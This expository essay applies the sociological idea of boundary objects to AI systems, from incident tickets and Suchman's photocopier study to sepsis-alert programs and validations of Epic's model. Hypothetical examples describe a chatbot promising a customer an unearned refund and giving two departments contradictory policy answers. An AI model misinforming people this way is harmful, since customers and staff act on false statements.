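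At a *pragmatic* boundary, the groups understand each other, but what suits one has drawbacks for the other. If the hospital lowers the score at which an alarm sounds, it will catch more patients early, but the nurses will have more alarms to answer. Wlazlak and colleagues, in *Integration Across Knowledge Boundaries During New Product Introduction*, explain that people at such a boundary have invested their knowledge in their practice and are often reluctant to change it. They have to negotiate their interests as well as translate, and change some of what they know, which Carlile calls transformation. The object should therefore let both sides see the consequences of a choice and try another. A table of the alarms and missed cases expected at each setting would do this better than the score alone. Carlile illustrates his framework with a shared engineering tool that a team used in early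 vehicle development.

Carlile differs from Star largely because he was writing about settings where people want to innovate. Unlike the museum's parties, the nurses and the hospital can't leave one another's interests alone, because a single alarm setting affects them all. An object can pass every part of the short test without resolving that dispute.

### Four things found around AI systems

Suppose a radiographer uses a program that marks suspicious areas on scans and shows a confidence score beside each. She sees a score of 87 per cent, looks again and makes her decision. Nobody else sees the score. However much it helps her, the score is not a boundary object, because only one group uses it. It would be one if the program counted as a second group, but that needs a separate argument. The scores would also become boundary objects if the hospital stored them and two groups relied on them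 for different work, with developers using them to find where the program was overconfident and radiographers using them to decide which scans to read twice.

A **shared incident ticket** is a much stronger candidate. Suppose a company's chatbot promises a customer a refund she isn't entitled to. A support worker opens a ticket with a number, a time, a short description and a status. Engineers attach the model version and the text it had received, then try to reproduce the fault. The support worker needs to know what to tell the customer, and a compliance officer needs to know whether the company must report the case. Each of them works on a fuller version of the case and returns to the ticket when they need something from the others.

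A single ticket may be too short-lived to count as a boundary object. It may be closed in an hour, so it is closer to Star's once-spoken sentence than to the museum's collection. It makes more sense to treat the ticket form and the practice of using it as the boundary object, and each ticket as one use of it. The museum's collecting form likewise stayed in use, while each sheet recorded a single animal.

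Use by three departments does little to show that a **dashboard** is a boundary object. Operations may watch how often the AI system fails, finance what each request costs, and legal how many people complain. If they look at separate pages of the dashboard, they share almost nothing. But suppose all three use the count of failed requests. Operations breaks it down by server, finance works out the wasted spending, and legal checks the failures against complaints. When they meet, they go back to the plain count. The dashboard, or at least that figure on it, is then a boundary object. It would not be one if the departments only said they used it, as the worm biologists did, or if management made everyone accept a single breakdown.

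A **programming interface**, the rules by which one program makes requests of another, usually isn't a boundary object, although it connects more parties than anything else on this list. A hospital's software might send a scan to a company's model through one and receive a list of findings. The engineers on the two sides want different things from the interface, so it has interpretive flexibility. But the part they share is its strictest part, since a request with a misnamed field returns an error and neither side can loosen the rules for its own convenience. In Carlile's terms, the interface deals with a syntactic boundary. It is closer to a standard, and can form part of an infrastructure on which people build boundary objects.

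Some would call this verdict too harsh. Star mentions that others had proposed computer operating systems as boundary objects, and she does not reject the idea. If an interface includes a free-text field that the two sides fill in and read in their own ways, the field is the better candidate, for much the same reason that the margins of the seizure sheets were more interesting than the boxes.

### What happens when someone fixes the loose form

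Boundary objects can turn into standards. According to Star, people, often administrators or regulators, try over time to control the movement between the loosely defined shared version and the more specific local ones, and to make them equivalent. Her example is mapping software. Older maps were often boundary objects, which each group could sketch on and adapt. Once an organisation ties every map to one set of coordinates and one database, the shared map differs much less from the one each group uses for its own work.

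A standard always leaves something out. Star calls the categories for these leftovers residual categories, and they have names like "none of the above" and "not elsewhere classified". She found a physical one in the archive of the Berkeley museum, where a box of receipts from an expedition to the Mojave Desert also held a dried-up bluebird and a letter. The letter's writer had picked up the bird in his front garden and hoped Grinnell could identify it. A curator told Star bluntly that a specimen without a label is only dead meat. The bluebird had no proper label or record of its habitat, so Grinnell could not put it in the collection, but he kept it.

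Outsiders can also fall into a residual category. Star argues that if they form alliances and work together, they may create new boundary objects. Administrators may later standardise those too, and the cycle starts again. The incident ticket could easily go through this cycle. Suppose the compliance department replaces the free description with a menu of twelve causes so it can count them. The counting improves, but the chatbot keeps making mistakes that match none of the twelve, and support workers file them under "other". After a few months, a support worker and an engineer, each for their own reasons, start a spreadsheet of the odd cases, and other people begin adding to it.

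Star considered the standardisation of climate data enormously helpful, and worried more about excesses such as electronic surveillance. Her account of the cycle is only a sketch. The mapping example covers the change from a boundary object to a standard, but she gives no equally full case of a residual category producing a new object. The order can also vary, since Grinnell's standard methods were part of the museum's success from early on. She thought many such cycles take decades or even centuries, so tracing one would require archives as well as fieldwork.

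## Whether a machine can be one of the parties

As long as only the radiographer uses her confidence score, it can be a boundary object only if the program that produced it counts as a second party. Anyone who speaks of a boundary object "between an AI system and its operator" takes for granted that the program does count, and there is a short argument against this:

- A boundary object connects two or more social worlds.
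- An AI system is neither a social world nor a member of one.
- An AI system and its operator therefore bring only one social world between them, the operator's.
- So nothing can be a boundary object between an AI system and its operator.

The claim that boundary objects connect social worlds comes from Star and Griesemer, who write that the objects "inhabit several intersecting social worlds". The claim about AI systems depends on the shared commitments that help hold a social world together. The scan program has a place in the radiographer's activity, but it is hard to say what it is committed to, because it has no patient, job or reputation to lose when it marks the wrong spot.

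### The people behind the machine

The simplest reply is that "between the AI system and its operator" is shorthand for a relation among the people who build, run, pay for and regulate the system. The machine is what their records are about, as the bobcat was at the museum. On this reading, the alarm in the chemical plant is a boundary object among the engineer, the operator and the inspector, and the reactor is not one of the parties.

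Some designers of AI systems already use the term this way. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2024) propose that a team building a chatbot work with its future users to make three boundary objects, which express the users' values in a form the team can build from. The parties are the team and the users. The chatbot can't be a party because it doesn't exist when the process starts.

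This reply accepts the objection and shows that it does little damage. It also forces people to name the other party, which is useful.

The view that the operator is really dealing with the developers is weaker when the machine does a lot that no person decided in advance. Suppose an operator corrects a program's output and the program responds by trying something else. The developers made their choices months earlier and don't know this is happening. One can still describe the exchange as one between the operator and the developers, but that description leaves out whatever produced the response.

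### The animals in the museum

Another reply is that the definition is narrower than the study it came from. The study counts animals among the museum's participants, so it seems unfair to exclude a computer program. Star and Griesemer call the dermestid beetles that cleaned the skeletons the museum's littlest allies, and report that the beetles escaped and ate specimens they were not supposed to. They also quote the 1911 field notebook of Louise Kellogg, Alexander's companion, who found that something had reached through a trap and taken the bait without springing it. She thought a civet and a raccoon had taken the bait.

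But Star and Griesemer do very little with this idea. They give a section to each main human party's vision of the museum and none to the animals. The animals that stole bait appear as an obstacle in the section on collectors, and they had no use for the label.

The beetles are a better case, because they handled the specimens. They got a meal from each carcass, and the curator got a clean skeleton. But a beetle could not recognise the carcass as the animal in the catalogue, or consult the catalogue to resolve a problem with the curator. The animals took part in the museum's work without using its boundary objects. They show that a participant doesn't have to be human, or even aware that it is participating, but they don't challenge the link between boundary objects and social worlds. Unlike the raccoon, a machine that was one of the parties would have to read the shared record and act differently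 depending on its contents.

### What the photocopier could detect

The best-known study of what a machine can take in is the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which examined a photocopier's help system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Customers had complained that a large copier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman watched new users in offices for about 20 hours and was as confused as they were, so she decided she needed video to find out what was going wrong.

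The help system was a computer attached to the same model of copier. Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading* that the idea behind such systems was that if users could not understand the machine, designers could make one that understood its users. A user first answered questions on a screen, such as whether the original was bound and how many copies they wanted. The program used the answers to select a plan for the job, then displayed the instructions one step at a time. It moved to the next step when it detected the effect of a particular action, such as closing a cover.

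The program started with the last step and worked backwards until it found a condition that the machine did not yet meet, then displayed the instruction for that condition. This often worked well. One pair decided to repeat a job at a reduced size, with their document still on the glass and the cover still closed. As they expected, the program skipped the instructions for placing the document and went straight to the start button. It skipped them because the cover was closed, since it had no record of what the pair had done before and could not detect whether a document was on the glass.

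Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time, many of them in pairs. She gave them jobs that she had seen newcomers struggle with, then left them alone. People working together tell each other what they think is happening, so the tapes recorded the pairs' reasoning without anyone asking for it.

Suchman arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first held everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it did detect. The third showed what the machine displayed or did in response, and the fourth gave the designers' rationale. The two middle columns were all that users and machine had in common. Most of what made the users' behaviour intelligible to Suchman, such as reading an instruction aloud and looking for the part it named, was in the first column. She compares the machine's access to a view through a keyhole.

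Several misunderstandings came from this arrangement. To copy a bound document, users had to open a large assembly called the Bound Document Aid, put the document on the glass, and slide a small cover over it. One pair closed the whole assembly instead. The program detected that the assembly was shut and went back to the instruction to open it. The users told each other they had already done that. They selected "Change task description", apparently hoping for a next step, and got the initial questions again. Then they selected "Help" and got help with those questions. Another pair made the same mistake but recovered when one of them noticed the word "slide" in the instruction.

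Another pair asked for five copies and got one. The program was working as designed, because it had to make a single unbound master before it could make the five copies. The users saw one sheet of paper and asked each other what to do. The display still showed the next step in the procedure, which didn't help them because they thought the procedure had failed.

The third case, like the successful one, involved a repeated job. Two users had made their master and their two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order. The machine could not detect this because nothing in it read the print. The users tried again without changing the job description, because they thought they were still copying a bound document. The program took them back to the beginning. They waited for it to move on, and one of them predicted that it would continue once it realised what they had done. When nothing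 happened, they tried to fool it by opening and closing the Bound Document Aid. Suchman points out that this would have worked if they had also moved the document cover. They finally changed their answer to "not bound", which was true of the master they now wanted to copy.

Some of the successes were accidental too. One user had begun to ask where the Bound Document Aid was when a picture of it appeared on the screen. The picture looked like a reply, but the program had changed the display on its own schedule.

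### Unequal access to the situation

Suchman uses "situation" to mean all the resources someone has for interpreting other people's actions and making their own understood. The users could rely on their eyes, their memories and each other, while the copier had only the designers' plan and the handful of states it could detect. Because of this inequality, the plan determined what the machine did, but the users had to work out the plan from the instructions.

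She compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can look around. The copier's users looked around constantly. In one case, two people could not make sense of "lift up and to the left" until they looked at the picture and saw that the instruction meant the whole assembly. The copier could not look around, so it could not fill in what its designers had left out of the plan.

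The copier was therefore a poor candidate for a party. Its instructions connected two groups with different work, the designers and the users, but the users could send back only button presses and the positions of covers. The designers could not see how anyone read their plan until Suchman filmed people using the machine. The reply that the real parties are people is correct for this machine.

### What changes when a system can see and converse

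A present-day assistant with a camera and a language model could avoid much of this trouble, because it could process an image of the wrong cover or a sentence saying that the master copy was already finished. Suchman notes that the copier had no access to its users' reports about their own situation, and she cites research suggesting that such access matters a great deal. In 1982, Burke compared ways of teaching people to assemble a toy water pump and found that whether the instructor and the learner could interact mattered more than whether the instructions were spoken or written.

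However, a camera does not give a machine the same access that a person has. Yang and Ma (2026), in *CrabOS*, observe that when someone asks an AI system to "continue editing this page", it can obtain a screenshot but still has to identify the page, the selected text and the position of the cursor. The person already knows these because they are working on the page. The operator, in turn, can lack access to how the machine works. Suchman could fill in her fourth column because the copier's designers had written down a plan. An operator working with a language model usually has no such plan, and the model's own explanation may not describe what produced its output.

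Conversation also makes it harder to notice what a machine has missed. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The counsellor answered at random, but the students still found advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they concluded that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose. A language model's answers are far from random, and they often reflect what the user has told it. But an operator's impression that a system understands the situation is weak evidence that it does, because people readily read understanding into answers that lack it.

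### Agents that work on the same files

The claim that a machine cannot be a party is harder to defend for language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions. An agent can open the incident ticket from the chatbot company, read the support worker's description, attach a log and change the status. It acts on what the record contains, unlike the raccoon, and it can also write something a person did not anticipate and has to interpret, unlike the copier.

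Yang and Ma, at Peking University, propose CrabOS, a whole computer environment built around this kind of sharing. They start from the problem that a person keeps the state of their work in windows and selections, while an agent keeps its own in a conversation and memory files, so someone has to copy, export or explain at each handover. In CrabOS, both work on the same text files. When a reader turns a page in the PDF viewer, the system writes the new position to a file that the agent can read. People and agents also use the system's functions through one entry point, which identifies who is asking, checks their permissions and can hold a request until a person approves it. If the system saves these requests, an agent taking over a task can read what the person just did.

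Much of that material would have been in Suchman's far left column. With CrabOS, page turns and edits become available to both sides. What the person said to a colleague or meant to do next remains unavailable to the machine unless somebody records it.

By building the system, Yang and Ma show that a person's current work and an agent's can share one set of files with one record of access. In their case studies, they compare its design with those of other agent systems and argue that it needs less special machinery for features such as memory and the coordination of several agents. They report no trials with users and no measurements of time, errors or misunderstandings, so "seamless" handovers are still a prediction. An existing application also needs a new interface before its contents can join the shared files, and Yang and Ma accept slower writing to disk as a trade-off.

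Even if CrabOS works as hoped, a shared file is not automatically a boundary object. In CrabOS, the person and the agent take turns on one task, usually with one goal, and the design is meant to remove the need for translation. Boundary objects are for people whose goals differ, so CrabOS more closely resembles the blackboard, a common store in early AI for programs working on one problem. CrabOS does leave some room for separate versions, since it has one type of file that people write for people, another that they write for agents, and a memory that agents write. If the agent and the person each worked from their own detailed notes and coordinated through a brief task file, the arrangement would be much more like the museum's.

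The remaining question is whether an agent can have commitments. Some agents already do, if commitment only means pursuing a goal for hours in a way that other people can plan their work around. But commitments in a social world usually involve more. The trapper could refuse the museum's terms, and Grinnell had a reputation to protect. An agent that follows its instructions has no comparable stake in the ticket. Yang and Ma's design reflects a similar difference. It gives the agent an identity in the record but may require authorisation for a broad change that the agent starts.

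An agent can arguably be a *user* of a boundary object without being a member of a social world. The object still needs at least two human groups to qualify under the 1989 definition, and the agent's reading and writing affect how well the object serves them. Anyone who wants to count the agent as a full party should say what commitments it has and how they differ from those of the people who deployed it. The issue doesn't arise under Star's Durkheim test, which evaluates a system by its usefulness to a community and doesn't require the system to belong to one.

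### The AI system as the boundary object

Some researchers suggest that the AI system is itself the boundary object. Kot and Leszczyński (2020), in *The concept of intelligent agent in business interactions*, ask whether a company's virtual assistant is an actor or a boundary object. They extend the concept of a business actor to deal with such assistants, and also draw attention to the assistant as a boundary object. The suggestion is plausible at first sight, because customers, support staff and engineers can all use one chatbot for their own purposes and call it by the same name.

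Using the same chatbot does not necessarily connect different groups of people. In *Boundary Work, Anyone?*, Einola, Khoreva and Myllymäki studied a chatbot at a large bank in Northern Europe and found that the people who dealt with it did so separately, within their own groups. The bot had several groups of users, but it apparently gave them little reason to deal with one another.

Star and Griesemer's 1989 comparison of boundary objects to "marginal people" raises a deeper difficulty. The term comes from sociology and refers to people who belong to more than one social world. Such a person may hide one membership, switch between memberships, or join others in the same position to form a new group. Objects, they wrote, "do not change themselves reflexively, or voluntarily manage membership problems", so people have to manage them. Their list of ways to handle conflicting views includes a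 "programmable" object, but each social world still moulds that object for itself.

Suppose a shop's sales and returns departments use the same chatbot to look up company policy. A sales assistant asks whether a customer can return an opened printer, and the chatbot answers that the customer can, within 30 days. A returns clerk asks about the same printer, and the chatbot answers that the shop accepts only unopened ones. When the customer brings the printer back, each department is sure it has followed the policy.

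The chatbot produced the difference itself, and neither department saw it happen. The trapper and Grinnell each interpreted a bobcat that stayed the same, so it is hard to call this plasticity, even though the chatbot has adapted to two groups. The cause might be the wording of the questions, separate instructions that somebody wrote for each department, a memory of earlier conversations, or chance variation in the model's output. Only the separate instructions would involve people deliberately adapting the chatbot to local needs, and even then the departments would need a common version to return to. Like Garfinkel's students, both departments might invent a sensible reason for the contradiction and carry on.

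Whether the chatbot changed itself "reflexively" depends on how strictly the word is defined. A model that gives varied answers while its settings stay fixed has not changed itself. An agent that keeps notes on what each department prefers, and rewrites them after every conversation, comes closer. Neither faces the questions of loyalty that trouble a marginal person. Star and Griesemer also observed this as a difference between people and objects, but did not make it a condition of the definition. In practice, though, groups need to know when an object adjusts itself to each of them, because otherwise they can't tell which parts of it they still share.

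For this reason, the claim that an AI system is a party is in tension with the claim that it is a boundary object. The more the chatbot manages its own dealings with each department, the more it resembles a go-between who works for both, and the less well it can serve as a common object. A saved version of a model that developers and outside auditors both test, and that nobody alters in the meantime, could well be a boundary object for them, but the same model may not be one when it answers questions in the shop.

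The shop could solve its immediate problem by making the chatbot attach the relevant clause of the returns policy to each answer. The policy would then be the boundary object between sales and returns. They could open the clause, see that it doesn't cover opened printers, and argue about that gap, which the chatbot had been filling in two different ways.

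## How a machine's internal state becomes an operator's action

The operator in the chemical plant opens a cooling valve without seeing inside the reactor. Several steps connect the reactor's state to the operator's action, and at each step somebody has decided what information to pass on and what to leave out. Most machines that warn people follow much the same sequence: internal state, readout, estimate, threshold, display, interpretation, action and feedback.

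Hospital programs that warn of sepsis are a good example of the chain from internal state to action, because researchers have measured them closely. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death if not treated in time. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe Sepsis Watch, which they built for the emergency department of Duke University's hospital in North Carolina.

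### From the patient's record to the phone call

Sepsis Watch works from a patient's electronic health record, which includes blood pressure, laboratory results and medical history. Clinicians on the team chose which entries its neural network would use, and the system's internal state consists of the values the network computes from them. This state does not include anything that nobody has entered in the record, such as how grey the patient looks.

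Once an hour, the network produces a single risk score for each patient. The score leaves out almost everything in the network's internal state, including which measurements raised the score. The developers chose not to try to make the network explain its scores, because regulations promote the same treatment for sepsis whatever its cause.

A score becomes an estimate when somebody specifies what it estimates, which here is the probability that the patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. Doctors have no single agreed definition of sepsis, so the team had to pick one, which excludes patients who are septic only by another. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a program from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, on 198,494 hospital visits. Sepsis occurred in 2.9 per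 cent of the visits by the definition most common in research, 2.0 per cent by one designed for public health surveillance, and 1.2 per cent by one based on the US government's quality reporting for hospitals. Like a species name at the Berkeley museum, "sepsis" is a loose term that everyone in a hospital can share, but developers have to train a program on one of the tighter definitions.

Sepsis Watch shows a patient in red when the score is above 60 per cent. This threshold does not distinguish a score of 61 from one of 95, or 59 from 2. The team chose it after several rounds of chart review. Only about one in five alerts at this threshold was correct, so a nurse who read "60 per cent" as the patient's actual chance of sepsis would have greatly overestimated the risk.

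The display is an iPad that shows a card for each patient. Red means high risk, and black means that the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. Clinicians chose the few other facts from the patient's record that appear on the card. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watched the iPad and telephoned the emergency physicians, who never saw the cards themselves.

The nurse and physician interpreted the card during that call. The written procedure required the nurse to call about every red or black card but did not allow her to diagnose or treat sepsis. She chose what to mention about the patient, and the physician decided which parts to believe. Even when unsure, the physician had to either start treatment or decide against it, and the patient's card then moved to a page headed "Treatment" or one headed "Screened".

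Feedback is information about what happened next, which people can use to correct the earlier links. *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI* (Steen, Timan and colleagues, 2024) explains why feedback is often poor. Staff investigate the people a program flags and rarely anyone else, so a case the program missed looks the same as one where nothing was wrong. Steen and colleagues suggest that staff also check a random sample of the people the program did not flag.

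A patient with untreated sepsis will usually get worse, so a hospital is more likely to learn about its misses than an office that looks for benefit fraud. But its records can still mislead. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted patients as septic only if clinicians had taken a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics, so the count leaves out untreated cases. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found that hospitals recorded sepsis about as often after switching to the new program as before, but this is only partly reassuring, because the previous program also produced alerts.

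### Two states, one message

Let *f* be the function that turns a machine's state into a message, including every step from the readout to the display. Let *g* be the rule the operator uses to turn a message into an action. When the machine is in state *s*, the operator's action is *g*(*f*(*s*)).

Now take two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that produce the same message:

*f*(*s*₁) = *f*(*s*₂), and therefore *g*(*f*(*s*₁)) = *g*(*f*(*s*₂)).

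The operator does the same thing in both states, even if they need different actions. In the chemical plant, *s*₁ could be an overheating reactor and *s*₂ a normal reactor with a faulty sensor. Both set off the alarm, so the operator opens the cooling valve either way, which is right in *s*₁ but may spoil the batch in *s*₂. More training would not help, because no rule *g* can distinguish two states that produce the same message.

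An operator who has ten possible actions but can receive only two messages will use at most two of those actions. This does no harm if all the states behind a message require the same response. For example, if a reactor can overheat in twenty ways and operating the same valve is the right response to all of them, the operator needs only one alarm. The engineer needs more detail because each cause requires a different repair. Whether a message leaves out too much therefore depends on whose action it is supposed to guide. With a boundary object, both people can use the same alarm, and the engineer can trace it back to her own detailed readings.

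The argument assumes that the operator acts only on the message. If the operator also has some context *c*, such as the reading on a second thermometer, the action becomes *g*(*f*(*s*), *c*), and two states with the same message can lead to different actions. Designers can therefore improve the message, for instance by adding an explanation to the alert, or give the operator the time and means to check other sources.

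### Requisite variety

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed a more general version of this idea, the law of requisite variety. Cybernetics studies how people, machines and their surroundings affect one another through feedback, and variety is the number of different states or responses something can have. As Steen and colleagues describe the law, a system can cope with changes in its environment only if its own variety matches the environment's.

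The law has a simple numerical form. Suppose twelve kinds of disturbance can hit a plant, and any one response leads to a different result for each disturbance. An operator with three responses can then reduce the twelve possible results to four at best, since 12 ÷ 3 = 4. Holding the plant to a single result would take at least twelve responses. The argument about *f* and *g* adds the condition that the operator must be able to tell which response to use. If the control room has only two messages, twelve valves give the operator no more control than two would.

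Steen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO combine requisite variety with boundary objects in two thought experiments. In one, two soldiers send five robots into recently attacked buildings. A drawing of only the soldiers and the robots has two feedback loops: the robots adjust their movements using their own sensors, and the soldiers redirect the robots after looking at the pictures they send back. A larger drawing adds the commanders, the records kept for later missions, the software company and the law. Steen and colleagues hope that people from different disciplines could use a drawing like this to discuss the system, each adding the part they know.

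The other thought experiment is about a program that flags possible fraud. Teams usually discuss such a program with an error matrix, which has four boxes for correct flags, false alarms, cases correctly left unflagged, and missed fraud. Steen and colleagues argue that these boxes are too crude. The box for correct flags can hold a deliberate fraudster, someone who made a mistake on a complicated form, and someone who didn't report groceries from a relative. The program gives the same message for these three different states, and all three people may get the same harsh treatment. Steen and colleagues propose that data scientists, lawyers and ethicists add such cases to the matrix together, which would make the extended matrix a boundary object.

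This is a sensible use of both ideas, but Steen and colleagues did not test it, and they accept that its effect on everyday projects is not yet known. A richer drawing gives more variety to the system's designers, but the fraud inspector still gets either a flag or no flag until somebody changes *f* in the program. More messages also take more attention to read, and an operator's attention is limited, so a hospital that replaced its single sepsis alert with twelve kinds might formally satisfy the law but overwhelm its nurses.

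### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, and its sepsis-alert program can use either of two thresholds. The lower threshold has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning it produces an alert for 80 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it produces no alert for 90 per cent of the patients without sepsis. The higher threshold has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent.

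At the lower threshold, the program catches 0.80 × 20 = 16 cases of sepsis and produces 0.10 × 980 = 98 false alerts. At the higher threshold, it catches 12 cases and produces about 29 false alerts.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis caught | 16 | 12 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 4 | 8 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 29 |
| All alerts | 114 | about 41 |
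| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 29% |

The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is low at both thresholds even though the program is right about most patients. Only 20 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, so a small error rate among the other 980 produces more false alerts than there are true ones.

Overall accuracy does not show this. Steen and colleagues often hear people claim that an algorithm is "98% accurate". In this hospital, a program that never produced an alert would be 98 per cent accurate, because it would be right about the 980 patients without sepsis. The lower threshold is about 90 per cent accurate and the higher one about 96 per cent, but either is more useful than having no alerts.

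Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches four more patients but adds about 69 false alerts, or roughly 17 for each extra patient. Which threshold someone should prefer depends on whether they think a missed case is more than 17 times as bad as a false alert, a judgment that can't be settled from the table.

The physician may well want the lower threshold, because she is responsible for particular patients, one of whom could die of a missed infection, and she receives only a few of the calls herself. If she thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary call, the extra alerts are clearly worth it.

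The nurse who makes the calls may prefer the higher threshold. At five minutes each, 114 calls take nine and a half hours and 41 take less than three and a half, which leaves her more time for other patients. She may also expect physicians to stop listening if she calls too often. Suppose they dismiss 30 per cent of the true alerts when most calls are a waste of time, but only 5 per cent when there are fewer calls. Then the lower threshold produces more calls with no benefit, because about 11 patients get treatment as a result of the alerts at either threshold.

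The manager has a fixed number of nursing hours. If the nurses can handle 60 alerts for every thousand patients, she may want a threshold between the two that produces just that many. She also has to consider the hospital's published record on sepsis treatment, which the nurse and the physician don't need to do during a call. All three can accept every number in the table and still disagree, which is what Carlile means by a pragmatic boundary.

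*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department where an earlier tool had produced so many false alerts that clinicians lost interest in it. The designers of its replacement chose a cutoff that gave up some sensitivity to avoid alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts when there are too many. The sensitivity was 76 per cent, below their goal of 80.

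### The nurses' work at Duke

An earlier warning system at Duke had failed in a similar way. It put a pop-up message in the patient's record, more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the messages. Sendak and colleagues therefore designed Sepsis Watch so that a nurse would look at each alert first and ring the physician, to reduce interruptions for physicians.

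An anthropologist with separate funding studied the result through 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The nurses had added a step that the designers did not plan. Before ringing a physician, they left the app and read the patient's full record so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions. One nurse called this "due diligence". The nurses were supplying the context *c* from the earlier argument. Two patients with identical red cards could get different treatment because a nurse had found out how they differed.

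The nurses also had to justify alerts that they could not explain. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes Dina Sarro, a nurse practitioner at Duke, on physicians asking why the program had picked out a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Some physicians reacted with indifference or suspicion. The nurses were reversing the usual direction of advice by telling physicians which patient to look at next, and they had to do it without appearing to give a diagnosis. Sendak and colleagues call part of this work emotional labour.

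In Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins call the nurses' work repair. They argue that a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, which someone has to mend before the system can work as intended. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* reports that the system at Duke broke norms and expectations, and that the nurses mended them using, among other things, what they knew about the team's schedules. *Sepsis Watch in Practice*, an essay that circulated on the Maintainers mailing list, describes such labour as necessary but undervalued and "often rendered invisible".

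This reading is what Star and Strauss call invisible work, labour that keeps a system running but appears in no formal description of it. The original plan for Sepsis Watch went straight from the card to the phone call. A manager who used that plan to decide how many nurses to assign would have left out the reading, and one who timed the calls might have mistaken it for delay. Sendak and colleagues on the Duke team did write about the work, however. They credited the nurses with a new expertise in judging sepsis from a distance and created a full-time post to work with clinical staff on the program.

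Information also went back to the developers. Clinicians and managers met every month to discuss complaints and individual cases, and the developers released a second version of the display two months into the pilot. They also kept a 55-inch monitor in their office showing the live app and summaries of its scores. The hospital introduced these measures together, so it is hard to say how much each one helped. Sendak and colleagues were describing their own program, and the trial of its effect on patients was still under way, so their study is better evidence of how people did the work than of whether patients benefited.

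Repair doesn't always succeed. In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Ruckenstein used documents and discussions with doctors to study Apotti, a data management platform in Finland. She found that disruption persisted even though the doctors made corrective clicks and changed their routines, and she calls some of the repair cosmetic. The Duke nurses could change how they prepared for a call, and the developers listened to them. Where neither is true, the staff's extra work may only hide how badly a system fits.

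### The 2021 test of Epic's model

Unlike Sepsis Watch, which served one hospital system, Epic's program was already in use at hundreds of US hospitals when a University of Michigan team tested it on the university's patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. In an external validation, people other than the developer check a program on patients whose data had not been used to build it.

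The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect program would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5. Epic's program reached 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

The team then counted alerts at a score of 6 or more, which was within the range Epic recommended. The program's sensitivity was 33 per cent and its positive predictive value 12 per cent. In 1,000 hospital stays, the scale used in the worked example, 70 would involve sepsis. The program would flag about 180 stays, including about 23 of those with sepsis, and miss the other 47 sepsis cases. This is worse than the result at either threshold in the example, even though sepsis was more common at Michigan, which should have raised the share of true alerts.

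An alert is most valuable when nobody has noticed the problem. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model flagged 33 per cent of patients with sepsis. Patients whom it flagged and clinicians had missed made up only 7 per cent of those with sepsis, so most of its correct alerts were about patients whom clinicians had also noticed.

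Part of the disagreement with Epic was over what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic was not wrong in its own analysis. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Billing codes are easy to collect from thousands of stays, but they are a poor guide to the hour when a patient became ill, which is what a nurse needs a warning to indicate.

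A later test suggested that the problem extended beyond Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent and a positive predictive value of 7.6 per cent. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### Sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026

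These results concern the first version of Epic's program. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The new version is better. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits between August 2023 and March 2025 at four US health systems, including Michigan again. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they set each site's threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the site closest to the worked example's higher threshold, specificity was 96 per cent, 1.8 per cent of visits involved sepsis,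 and one in five flagged patients had it.

The score needed to catch 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Georgia. At these thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in Cleveland or Georgia. A nurse who moved between these hospitals would see the same 0-to-100 scale but have to relearn what a 30 meant. The score may be a good boundary object within one hospital, where everybody uses the same version and threshold, but it is not robust enough to be one between hospitals.

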